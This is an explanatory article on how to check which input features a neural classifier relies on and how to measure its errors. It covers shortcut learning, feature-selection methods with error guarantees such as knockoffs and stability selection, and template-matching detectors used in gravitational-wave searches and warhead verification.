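# Checking that a neural classifier uses the intended features, and measuring its errors

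## What a classifier relies on and how often it errs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as a spam filter or a program that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Programmers can write the rules by hand, but for images, sound and text they now mostly train the program instead. They collect examples with known answers, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make its output match the labels as closely as it can. In a neural network, those numbers are the strengths of connections between layers of simple units. A deep network has many layers and often millions of connections. Nobody specifies which properties of the input the network should use. Training determines them, and the resulting connection strengths give little indication of which ones they are.

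Anyone who wants to use a classifier therefore needs to know how often it errs and what in the input its answers depend on. Statisticians have standard ways to measure errors, but methods for finding out what a network depends on are much less settled. People can easily mistake a low error rate for evidence that the network depends on the right features.

### Measuring errors

Most classifiers first produce a score for each input, for instance an estimated probability of a collapsed lung. A threshold turns the score into a decision: at or above it the answer is "yes", below it "no". Since the truth also has two values, each case ends in one of four ways. A sick patient whom the classifier flags is a true positive, and a sick patient whom it passes over is a false negative. Among healthy patients, a flag is a false positive and no flag is a true negative. Two ratios sum up the counts:

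- detection rate = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- false-positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

The detection rate is also called sensitivity, recall or the true-positive rate. Medical papers tend to report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold can raise the detection rate and the false-positive rate but never reduce them, so neither means much alone. For example, a program that flags everybody has a detection rate of 100%.

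The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps surgeons choose between a conservative and an advanced operation. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Choosing that ratio is a medical judgement and cannot be done from statistics alone.

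Statisticians evaluate a classifier's scores across all thresholds by plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at each threshold and measuring the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women whose data were not used to build it. The AUC measures only ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, but no patient would then reach the 10% threshold.

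Prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive where the classifier is used, is a property of the population rather than the classifier. How far an alarm can be trusted depends on it. For a classifier with a detection rate of 68% and a false-positive rate of 4%, about 94 of every 100 alarms are correct when half of all cases are positive, but only about 47 are correct when 5% of cases are positive.

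All these figures come from a test set, a batch of labelled examples that the developers keep out of training. The figures describe the population that batch came from. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, stress that developers must keep out of training whatever will be new when the classifier is used. If X-rays from the same hospitals appear in both training and test data, the result cannot support a claim about a new hospital, even if it barely changes when the developers repeat the split.

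Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a classifier and the data it receives in use. If only the prevalence of the disease changes, and sick and healthy patients each look as they did before, the detection rate and the false-positive rate stay the same. If the sick patients themselves look different, or some cue no longer occurs with the disease, both rates can change a lot.

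### Clever Hans

A horse named Hans is the classic example of scoring well for the wrong reasons. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a Berlin schoolteacher, exhibited the stallion, which answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and a zoo director, looked for tricks and found none.

In *Clever Hans* (1907, in English 1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse with number cards for it to tap out. Hans was right in 98% of the 42 trials where the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of the 49 trials where nobody present could see the card. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that fatigue or distraction could not explain the difference. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when the questioner was in view, and 2 out of 35 when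 the questioner was out of view. Hans was responding to a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number.

Blocking a cue only partly can make it look irrelevant, as an earlier round of the blinder test showed. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans was right in 72% of those trials. If Pfungst had counted them as trials in which the horse could not see the questioner, Hans would have scored about 50% without sight of the questioner. Several observers had concluded from such trials that the horse needed no visual signs.

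The 98% figure was accurate whenever the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, but it was not evidence of arithmetic.

### Intended features and shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe many failures of neural networks as shortcut learning. For example, a network recognises cows well in ordinary photographs but fails on a cow at the beach, because it learned to rely on grass, which predicted the label "cow" well enough in training. An intended feature is a property of the input that the designers want the network to base its decision on, such as the animal in this example. A shortcut, such as the grass, is an unintended property that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

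Their smallest demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network learned to tell them apart and did well on new images with the same layout. Its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, because it had learned location. It could also have classified the original images by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answers on data of the original kind, so no amount of such data can distinguish between them. Shape is the right rule only because people expect it to be, and nothing in the data marks it as such. For complicated tasks, people usually can't write down what they expect precisely, which is why they use training.

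The idea has many names, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list several research communities that work on it but mostly cite only their own members. They also explain that shortcuts survive development because the test data often contain the same false cue as the training data, so scores stay high until the classifier goes into use.

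There is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut either. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, identify three in use: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can upset. A tube in a patient's chest would be a shortcut to a diagnosis under the first two definitions but hardly under the third, because it is large and tiny changes are unlikely to stop a classifier from detecting it. Li and colleagues propose another definition and prove that, given a feature that determines the label, any classifier with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has a shortcut relative to that feature. Their definition seems too broad for the purpose here, because it attributes a shortcut even to a classifier that relies on the right part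 of the image but misreads a blurred one.

Theory gives some reasons to expect networks to learn shortcuts, but results differ on whether the shortcut still dominates at the end of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a simple setting in which the true label depends on a combination of inputs and an easier false cue is also present. It proves that under stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that updates a network after each small batch of examples, the false cue competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it. Li and colleagues also found that networks learned the easy cue first, using handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label, but their networks later relied mainly on the digit's shape. In their analysis, small-batch training actually favours the real feature, assuming the network already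 has separate parts for each feature. Because the outcome depends on the setting, a designer still has to examine the particular network.

### An invented example: chest drains

Suppose a hospital wants a network that finds collapsed lungs. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. The test set has 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them with a collapsed lung. Of those 200 patients, 90% already have a drain. 5% of the other 800 patients also have one, for other reasons.

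A network that responds only to drains would flag 180 of the 200 collapsed lungs and 40 of the 800 other X-rays, a detection rate of 90% at a false-positive rate of 5%. These rates look respectable even though the network would miss all 20 patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain. Those patients have not been treated yet and most need the alarm.

By comparison, a hypothetical second network responds to the intended feature, the faint line along the edge of the collapsed lung, but often misreads it because many images are blurred. It finds 70% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients, with or without a drain. Both networks are then used in an emergency department where every patient has the X-ray before treatment and nobody has a drain. To keep the arithmetic simple, each network gives only two scores, high and low.

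| | Drain network | Lung-edge network |
|---|---|---|
| Test set: detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| Test set: false-positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| Test set: AUC | 0.925 | 0.80 |
| Emergency department: detection rate | 0% | 70% |
| Emergency department: false-positive rate | 0% | 10% |
| Emergency department: AUC | 0.5 | 0.80 |

A team choosing by test score would pick the drain network, whichever measure it used. In the emergency department that network would never raise an alarm, so staff who counted only false alarms would find no errors. The lung-edge network relies on the intended feature but still misses 60 of the 200 sick patients in the test set, which may be too many for any use. What a classifier relies on therefore cannot be inferred from how often it errs, or vice versa.

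The example exaggerates a real problem. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Kina and Petersen (2026) found in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that large pretrained image models still have this problem with drains.

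One might reply that the features don't matter so long as somebody measures the errors in the right place. Test the drain network in the emergency department and the trouble is plain, with no need to ask what it responds to. There is a lot to this. But it takes labelled cases from every place of use, ideally before use begins, and again whenever treatment or equipment changes. Knowing what to suspect is also much cheaper. Once somebody thinks of drains, the 20 undrained patients in the original test set are enough to expose the network, without a single new X-ray. (The stars and moons allowed no such check, because there the false cue matched the label without exception.)

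A classifier that uses the right features still needs further testing. Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as one that also works on unfamiliar data, but that is closer to a definition than a finding. A new scanner might blur the lung's edge more than the old one did, which would lower the 70% detection rate even if the classifier used no shortcut. The designer also needs the error rates to set the threshold.

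### Three routes

People have tried to get both answers in broadly three ways.

They can choose the features beforehand, so that the classifier receives only a few measurements that somebody understands. This was normal in image analysis until 2012, when, according to The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), a deep network with learned weights outperformed hand-made features on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. In the hospital example, the team would give the classifier a measurement of the lung's edge and leave out the drain. The protection comes from human judgement, because a purely statistical rule for choosing features would pick "drain present" if it were on the list, since it predicts the label so well.

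Designers can have a detector match data against a template, a stored description of the expected signal. The detector computes how closely new data resemble the template and raises an alarm when the resemblance exceeds a threshold. The designers specify the signal in advance, so this method suits signals whose form they know from physics or long observation. A collapsed lung would be a poor candidate because its outline differs from patient to patient.

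Another option is to train a deep network on the whole input and analyse it afterwards. Delzer and Bender survey the tools for doing this. Some score each part of an image by its contribution to the output, some construct the smallest change that would flip the decision, and some group many such explanations to look for an unexpected strategy. In their own experiments, one of the grouping tools struggled when very few examples lacked the false cue. Here, the 20 untreated patients are the few examples that lack it.

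There are several kinds of evidence on these routes. A mathematical guarantee covers every case that meets its assumptions. An experiment with a planted feature, a cue that the researchers added to the data, can show whether a method recovers a known answer for cues of that sort. Trials of templates and networks on the same signals show which errs less on those signals. Edited inputs show whether changing one property changes the output. Data from new places show whether an error rate holds there, though not why.

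## What feature selection can guarantee

In the hospital example, somebody had to think of chest drains before the team could leave them out. Nobody can go through thousands of gene measurements that way, so statisticians use feature selection, in which a statistical rule chooses which input variables a model may use or identifies which ones carry information about the label. A network trained on every variable may still ignore an informative one or respond to a useless one. Some selection rules come with a proven limit on how many useless variables they let through.

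### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

A filter scores each variable before anyone trains a classifier. A common score is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the variable X reduces uncertainty about the label Y, in bits:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values and is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. In the hospital's test set, the label has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Knowing whether a drain is present removes 0.44 bits, and knowing the lung-edge network's yes-or-no output removes only 0.21, so a filter would rank the drain first.

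Scoring variables one at a time also tends to fill the list with near-duplicates. A filter called mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) starts with the highest-scoring variable. At each later step, it takes each remaining variable's mutual information with the label, subtracts its average mutual information with the variables already on the list, and adds the variable with the largest result. mRMR still misses variables that matter only in combination. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two fair coin tosses, where the label is 1 when exactly one coin shows heads. Each coin alone has zero mutual information with the label, but the two together determine it.

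A wrapper trains the classifier itself on a subset of the variables, measures the error on data held back from training, and then tries another subset. It can find the pair of coins, because the subset containing both gives perfect predictions. But 30 variables already have more than a billion subsets, so analysts search greedily instead of trying them all. Forward selection adds the variable that lowers the error most in each round, and backward elimination starts with all the variables and drops the least useful one in each round. Forward selection can miss the coins, because neither lowers the error unless the other is already included.

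Embedded methods select variables during training. The best known is the LASSO, which fits a linear model by finding the weights β that minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

The left-hand term is the squared prediction error, and λ sets how heavily the weights are penalised. The penalty rises at the same rate however small a weight is, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it away reduces the error faster than it increases the penalty. For uncorrelated variables of unit length, the LASSO moves each ordinary least-squares weight towards zero by λ/2, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 1, weights of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.3 become 1.5, 0.3 and 0. For classification, analysts replace the squared error with a loss suited to categories.

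A random forest handles more complicated relationships. It combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of questions about single variables. To measure a variable's importance, analysts shuffle its values among the cases and see how far the accuracy drops. This ranks the variables but provides no principled cut-off. The method's developers proposed a significance score, but Candès and colleagues note that it has no theoretical justification.

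Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, extend the LASSO to neural networks. They add a direct linear connection, with weight θⱼ, from each input variable to the output, alongside an ordinary network with weights W. Training minimises

L(θ, W) + λ Σ |θⱼ|, subject to |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M |θⱼ| for every unit k in the first hidden layer

where L is the prediction error on the training data. If the penalty pushes θⱼ to zero, the constraint forces every weight from variable j into the first layer to zero as well, and the variable drops out of the whole network. Setting M to zero gives the plain LASSO, while a very large M gives an ordinary network. Training begins with all the variables and raises λ in small steps until none are left. The analyst gets a series of networks with fewer and fewer inputs, and can compare their errors on data held back for the purpose.

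### Selection bias

Because these methods use the labels to choose variables, analysts can easily mismeasure the resulting classifier's error. Analysts with little data usually estimate error by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

The lecture slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* give the textbook example of feature selection biasing an error estimate. An analyst has 50 samples and 5,000 predictors, keeps the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the labels, and cross-validates a classifier on those 100. If the predictors are pure noise, the true error is 50%, but the cross-validation estimate is zero.

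Chance correlations explain this. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random predictor and the labels is typically about 0.14 in magnitude. Among 5,000 such predictors, about 100 will have a correlation greater than 0.33 in magnitude. The analyst chose those 100 using all 50 labels, including the labels of samples that later served as test data, so the chance correlations hold in the test parts too. Choosing the predictors again in each round, using only the training parts, fixes the problem.

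Researchers have made this mistake on real data. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes a 2002 re-examination by Ambroise and McLachlan of studies with fewer than 100 samples and thousands of predictors. Cross-validation had given error rates close to zero, but the error was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on samples kept out of both feature selection and training. When Ambroise and McLachlan scrambled the labels in one data set, the cross-validation estimate stayed at zero. According to *Molecular signatures from omics data*, a review of tests based on genes and other molecules, the literature is full of such underestimates.

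The bias can also make a real signal look stronger than it is. The slides reanalyse a breast cancer study in which researchers picked 70 of 4,918 genes by their correlation with the outcomes of 78 patients. In a model that also included clinical measurements such as age and tumour size, the gene score had a weight of 4.1 when the genes were chosen using data from the same patients. When each patient's score came from genes chosen without that patient's data, the weight fell to 1.5.

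*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, allows feature selection before cross-validation if it ignores the labels, for example by keeping the 1,000 predictors that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) questions this exception.

Even correct cross-validation measures only how well the whole procedure predicts, and a list of variables can predict well even when many of them are irrelevant. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, used 115 measurements of vitamin production in a bacterium, each paired with the activity of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any link between those genes and vitamin production. A LASSO with λ chosen by cross-validation still included 14 of the shuffled genes. Small weights on irrelevant genes do little harm to predictions,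 and a λ large enough to remove them would also shrink the useful weights.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy is to repeat the selection on many random halves of the samples. The analyst runs the LASSO (or any other selector) on each half and keeps only the variables selected in at least a share π of the runs. In the vitamin data, at least four of the six real genes then stood out clearly from the shuffled ones. A version that also varied the penalty at random from gene to gene ranked all six above every shuffled gene.

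The method comes with a bound. If there are p variables and each run picks q of them on average, then

expected number of noise variables on the final list ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

for any π above one half. With 1,000 variables, 20 picks per run and a cut-off of 90%, that comes to 400 / (0.8 × 1,000), or half a false selection.

The proof considers pairs of halves that share no samples. A run includes any given noise variable with probability at most q/p, so both runs of a pair include it with probability at most (q/p)². There are at most p noise variables, so the expected number included by both runs is at most q²/p. Dividing by 2π − 1 accounts for the method counting single runs rather than pairs.

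The step to q/p needs two assumptions. The selector must do no worse than random guessing, and the noise variables must be interchangeable, so that the selector favours none of them. The second assumption is hard to believe for real data, where some noise variables correlate with real ones and the selector picks them more often. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) points out that the bounds for Shah and Samworth's revised method, in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), require neither assumption. These bounds instead limit the number of variables on the list that the underlying selector would rarely pick, whether or not those variables are noise, so they do not cover a misleading variable that the selector reliably picks.

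### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false selections among the variables selected. Barber and Candès (2014) explain in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* that if a method holds this rate at 10% and selects 100 variables, one can expect at most about 10 to be false.

That requires a definition of "false". Candès and colleagues call a variable null if it adds no information about the label for someone who already has all the other variables. A variable that only correlates with an informative one is therefore null, though a filter would give it a good score. If a table lists the same length in millimetres and in inches, both columns are null even if the length predicts the label, since neither adds anything to the other.

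The analyst first makes a fake copy of every variable, called a knockoff, without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the variables and knockoffs unchanged. Shuffling each column would not achieve this, because a shuffled column loses its correlations with the other columns. A null variable that correlates with a relevant one could then score higher than its shuffled copy and look important.

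Next, the analyst trains a model on the real variables and the copies together and measures the importance of each. The statistic for variable j is the difference

Wⱼ = importance of variable j − importance of its copy

With a LASSO, the importance can be the absolute value of the weight. An informative variable should have higher importance than its copy, giving it a large positive W. A null variable and its copy are equally likely to have the higher importance, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of variables with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate, if anything slightly too high, of the number of null variables with W at or above t.

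Finally, the analyst selects every variable with W at or above a threshold t. For a target rate q, this is the smallest t at which

(1 + number of W at or below −t) / (number of W at or above t) ≤ q

Suppose q is 0.1, and at some t there are 20 variables above t and 1 below −t. The ratio is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, which just passes. If a lower t gives 24 above and 2 below, the ratio is 3/24 = 0.125, which is too high. If all other lower values of t also fail, the analyst keeps the 20. The extra 1 in the numerator makes the guarantee exact. But it also means that at q = 0.1 the method selects at least ten variables or none, so it would be a poor choice for a problem with four relevant variables.

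In the 2014 version, the guarantee holds only if the label depends linearly on the variables, with Gaussian noise, and there are more samples than variables. Candès and colleagues removed these conditions. Their version works with any relationship between variables and label, any number of variables, and any measure of importance that treats originals and copies the same way, including one from a neural network. But the analyst must know the joint distribution of the inputs exactly, because the copies have to reproduce it.

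That is realistic in some fields. Geneticists who cross two strains know the odds of each combination of genes, and geneticists often have far more genomes than diagnoses, which they can use to estimate the distribution. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) prove in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that when the distribution is only an estimate, the false discovery rate can rise above the target in proportion to the error in the estimate. Control can fail completely, for example, when the copies match only the averages and correlations of variables that often take extreme values. Their bound describes the worst case, and the rate in practice may be much lower.

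Nobody can write down the distribution of a neural network's typical inputs, such as photographs or recordings. *DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) generates the copies with a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce new samples resembling its training data. In simulations, it kept the false discovery rate at the target. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) feeds variables and copies into one network and measures importance by how large λ can get before the weights reach zero. Its copies match only the correlations, which is enough for Gaussian inputs but not in general.

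In *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, Sawaya (2025) measures how strongly the trained network's output changes with each input variable, and combines the results from separate parts of the data, without using copies. He proves that this method approximately controls the false discovery rate when the number of variables is large, for networks of any depth and at any preset point in training. But the proof doesn't cover variables with discrete values or some kinds of correlation, and it requires a first layer that connects every input to every unit, which standard image networks don't have. Sawaya also notes that a procedure that selects nothing has a false discovery rate of zero, and his theorem, like most work in the field, doesn't guarantee that the method will find the relevant variables.

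### The case for choosing features first

If LassoNet removes a variable, the classifier never receives it, so changing that variable alone cannot alter the output for any input. This requires no experiment to confirm, and few tests of a trained network can support so broad a claim. A short list of remaining variables also lets a specialist consider whether each will mean the same thing at another hospital.

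Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a wider argument of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation that matched a complicated model on every input would be as complicated as the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user can't tell which. She concludes that important decisions should use models simple enough for people to read directly. She also disputes that such models are less accurate where the inputs are meaningful measurements. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending.

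This argument is strong for tables of measurements, and anyone who wants to use a deep network on them should show what it adds. But the argument depends on people understanding the inputs and examining the list.

### Relevance, causes and shortcuts

As long as the lung-edge measurement is imperfect, a chest drain adds information about the label, so it is not null. A knockoff procedure that selects it makes a true discovery, which does not raise the false discovery rate. The drain is a consequence of the collapsed lung, but the definition of a null variable does not distinguish between causes of the label, consequences of it and variables that happen to accompany it. The definition also depends on the population that supplied the data, so the same variable is null in the emergency department, where patients have no drains.

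Deleting the drain from the list may not be enough either. If the table also records which ward the patient came from, and most patients on one ward have drains, a classifier can use the ward as a substitute for the drain. Removing a variable guarantees only that the classifier can't use it directly, because the remaining variables may still carry some of the same information.

### Pixels and words

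Feature selection works on variables that mean the same thing in every case, which pixels seldom do. The pixel that shows the edge of the lung in one X-ray may show a rib in the next because the patient stood further to the left. Neighbouring pixels are also so alike that each adds almost no information to the rest, so nearly all of them are close to null. Lemhadri and colleagues used LassoNet to tell handwritten fives from sixes with 220 pixels, but those digits are all centred and of similar size. Individual words have the same problem as pixels, since "no sign of collapse" and "sign of collapse" differ by a word that means little by itself.

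Lemhadri and colleagues assume that the data is already in a suitable form. For an X-ray, that might mean measuring the lung's edge first and then selecting among such measurements. But if a neural network does the measuring, the designer has to find out what that network relies on.

### Selectors that leak the label

One apparent way to avoid the problem with pixels is to choose different features for each input. A selector network picks a few pixels from each image, and a predictor network, trained jointly with the selector, receives only those pixels. The selected pixels are supposed to explain the predictor's answer.

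Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, discuss a pair of this kind that classified handwritten digits with full accuracy from a single pixel per image. The selector had in effect identified the digit itself and passed the answer on through its choice of pixel. The pixel's content hardly mattered. Oosterhuis and colleagues illustrate the trick with two independent features, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the label:

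| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | What the predictor sees | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Feature 1 is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Feature 2 is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Feature 2 is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The predictor sees three of the eight values and is always right. Knowing only that feature 1 is 1, the label should still be either 1 or 2. But this selector shows feature 1 only when both features are 1, so showing it reveals that the hidden feature is also 1.

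Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector leaks nothing if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features it selects. The selector in the table breaks this rule because, in the two rows where feature 1 is 1, whether it shows feature 1 depends on feature 2. Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), reveals features in rounds. It bases each choice only on what it has already revealed and never hides a revealed feature, so hidden values cannot influence the selection. For the predictor to always be right on the problem in the table, any selector that follows the rule must reveal both features every time.

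## How template detectors fix their error rates in advance

Feature selection limits what a classifier can use, but developers still have to find its error rates by testing. Designers who know the exact form of a signal and the statistics of the noise can calculate a detector's false-positive and detection rates before it processes any data. They can also prove that no other detector would do better on that problem. Radar engineers developed such detectors in the 1940s, and astronomers now search for gravitational waves with them. Arms-control researchers have built a looser version to check nuclear warheads.

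### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose a detector receives some data x and has to decide whether they contain a known signal plus noise, or noise alone. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are in the two cases:

Λ(x) = p(x | signal plus noise) / p(x | noise alone)

If Λ is 20, these data would turn up 20 times as often with the signal as without it. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that if a test reports a signal whenever Λ exceeds a threshold, no other test with the same or a lower false-positive rate has a higher detection rate.

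The designers decide for every possible x whether it should count as a "yes". Including x adds p(x | noise alone) to the false-positive rate and p(x | signal plus noise) to the detection rate. To get the highest detection rate within a fixed limit on false positives, they should start with the data that add the most detection per unit of false positives, which are the data with the highest Λ, and stop when they reach the limit. Replacing any of these data with others that add the same total to the false-positive rate can't raise the detection rate.

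The designers can calculate the ratio exactly for a known signal in known noise. For chest X-rays, nobody can write down either probability, and a trained network's score at best approximates the ratio.

### The matched filter

Take a series of measurements xᵢ, each containing independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², and a template with the values sᵢ. Putting the Gaussian formula into the ratio and taking logarithms gives

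ln Λ(x) = (1/σ²) Σ xᵢsᵢ − (1/2σ²) Σ sᵢ²

The second sum contains only the template, so it does not depend on the data. The detector therefore needs only the first sum. It multiplies the data by the template point by point and adds up the results.

Real instruments are noisier at some frequencies than at others. Designers allow for this with a noise-weighted inner product:

⟨x|s⟩ = 4 Re ∫ x̃(f) s̃*(f) / Sₙ(f) df

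Here x̃(f) and s̃(f) are the Fourier transforms of the data and the template, which give the strength and phase of each at frequency f. The asterisk stands for the complex conjugate, and Re takes the real part, so a frequency contributes most when the data and the template are in phase. Sₙ(f) is the noise power at frequency f, and dividing by it gives more weight to frequencies with less noise. The integral covers the positive frequencies in the instrument's range, and the factor 4 comes from leaving out the negative ones.

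The matched-filter signal-to-noise ratio is

ρ = ⟨x|s⟩ / √⟨s|s⟩

The denominator is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Dividing by it puts ρ on a standard scale. With noise alone, ρ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the signal present, the mean rises to √⟨s|s⟩ and the standard deviation stays at 1. Tables of the Gaussian distribution then supply both rates for any threshold. For a signal of strength 5:

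| False alarms allowed | Threshold on ρ | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 in a single look | 3.09 | 97% |
| 1 in a million in a single look | 4.75 | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 over 10,000 independent looks | 5.20 | 42% |

The last row applies when the signal might arrive at any of 10,000 moments, so each look can have a false-alarm probability of only about one in ten million. A signal would need a strength of about 7.1 to bring the detection rate back to 97%. On a continuous stream with one independent look per second, a threshold of 3.09 would give a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and a threshold of 4.75 about every 12 days.

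The designers know what this detector relies on because they chose it. The data affect the decision only through ρ, so a change that doesn't alter ρ has no effect on the decision. Nobody has to analyse the detector afterwards to check whether it relies on an unintended feature like the chest drain.

But the guarantee applies only to the match with the template, not to what produced the data. Anything that partly resembles the template also raises ρ. For example, a burst of interference of strength 50 whose shape overlaps the template by only 10% raises ρ by 5, the same amount as the real signal in the table.

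### Template banks and failed assumptions

Pairs of neutron stars give off gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time, as they spiral together and merge. Physicists can calculate the waveform, but it depends on the stars' masses and spins, which nobody knows beforehand. Astronomers therefore use a bank of templates, one for each of many combinations of masses and spins. In *A binary neutron star merger search pipeline powered by deep learning*, McLeod, Beveridge and colleagues (2025) built a bank of 30,858 templates for stars of one to three solar masses, spaced so that a signal between two templates loses at most 2% of its signal-to-noise ratio. A signal of strength 5 would drop to 4.9 at worst, lowering the detection rate at the one-in-a-million threshold from 60% to 56%.

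The number of comparisons has a larger effect, since every template is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. Neighbouring templates are so similar that their outputs are correlated, so the 30,858 templates provide fewer than 30,858 independent chances. For the simple detector above, a threshold of about 5.4 would keep the overall false-alarm probability at a single moment at or below 1 in 1,000, however similar the templates are.

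The phase of the wave is unknown too. McLeod and colleagues follow the usual approach, which is to compute the match for all phases at once and keep its overall size. Noise alone then produces higher values, so the threshold has to rise. For a single test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it rises from 3.09 to 3.72, and the detection rate for a signal of strength 5 falls from 97% to about 92%. The lemma also no longer fully applies, because it concerns one fully specified signal. Choosing the template with the highest output is sensible, but nobody can prove in general that it's the best test.

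Changes in the noise cause more trouble. Sₙ(f) is estimated from recorded data, and although McLeod and colleagues recalculate it for each week, the noise can change in the meantime. If the noise is 20% louder than the estimate, ρ has a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, and a threshold of 4.75 produces about 37 false alarms per million looks instead of one.

The instruments also produce glitches, short bursts of non-Gaussian noise that can give a high ρ. One overlapped with the first neutron-star merger that astronomers detected. Search programs therefore check whether two observatories registered the signal at nearly the same time, and whether the data fit the template in detail. To estimate the false-alarm rate, they collect a large background of noise events and count how often these score as high as the candidate, instead of using the Gaussian table. The rate is then measured, as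 it would be for a neural network, though the designers still know what the template contains.

### Comparing warheads with a template

Under past treaties between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and assigned each an agreed number of warheads. Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that a treaty limiting the warheads themselves would require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. Researchers have proposed measuring the object's radiation behind an information barrier, a device that processes the measurement and displays only pass or fail.

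Inspectors can test an item for agreed attributes, such as at least two kilograms of plutonium. This resembles choosing features by hand, and any object with the listed attributes passes. Alternatively, they can record the gamma-ray spectrum of a reference warhead (the number of gamma rays at each energy) and use it as a template to compare with other items. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat, but the template is secret and needs protection between inspections.

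The best-known template system is TRIS, which Sandia National Laboratories built in the United States. As Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) describe in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, it sorts the gamma rays into 17 broad energy channels and computes

χ²ᵣ = average over the channels of (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Mᵢ is the inspected item's count in channel i and Tᵢ is the template's, both after subtracting background radiation. σᵢ² is the expected variance between two genuine items, which combines the random scatter of the counts with an allowance for isotopic differences between warheads. TRIS accepts the item if χ²ᵣ is below 4. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) say that TRIS uses 16 channels and find it remarkable that so few are enough.

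If "yes" means a match, accepting a fake is a false positive and rejecting a genuine warhead is a false negative. The designers of the signal detector could fix its false-positive rate because they knew how noise behaves. The designers of a warhead detector know how genuine warheads behave, so their threshold fixes the false-negative rate instead. They can't fix the false-positive rate in advance because it depends on the fake, and nobody can list every fake a cheating state might build.

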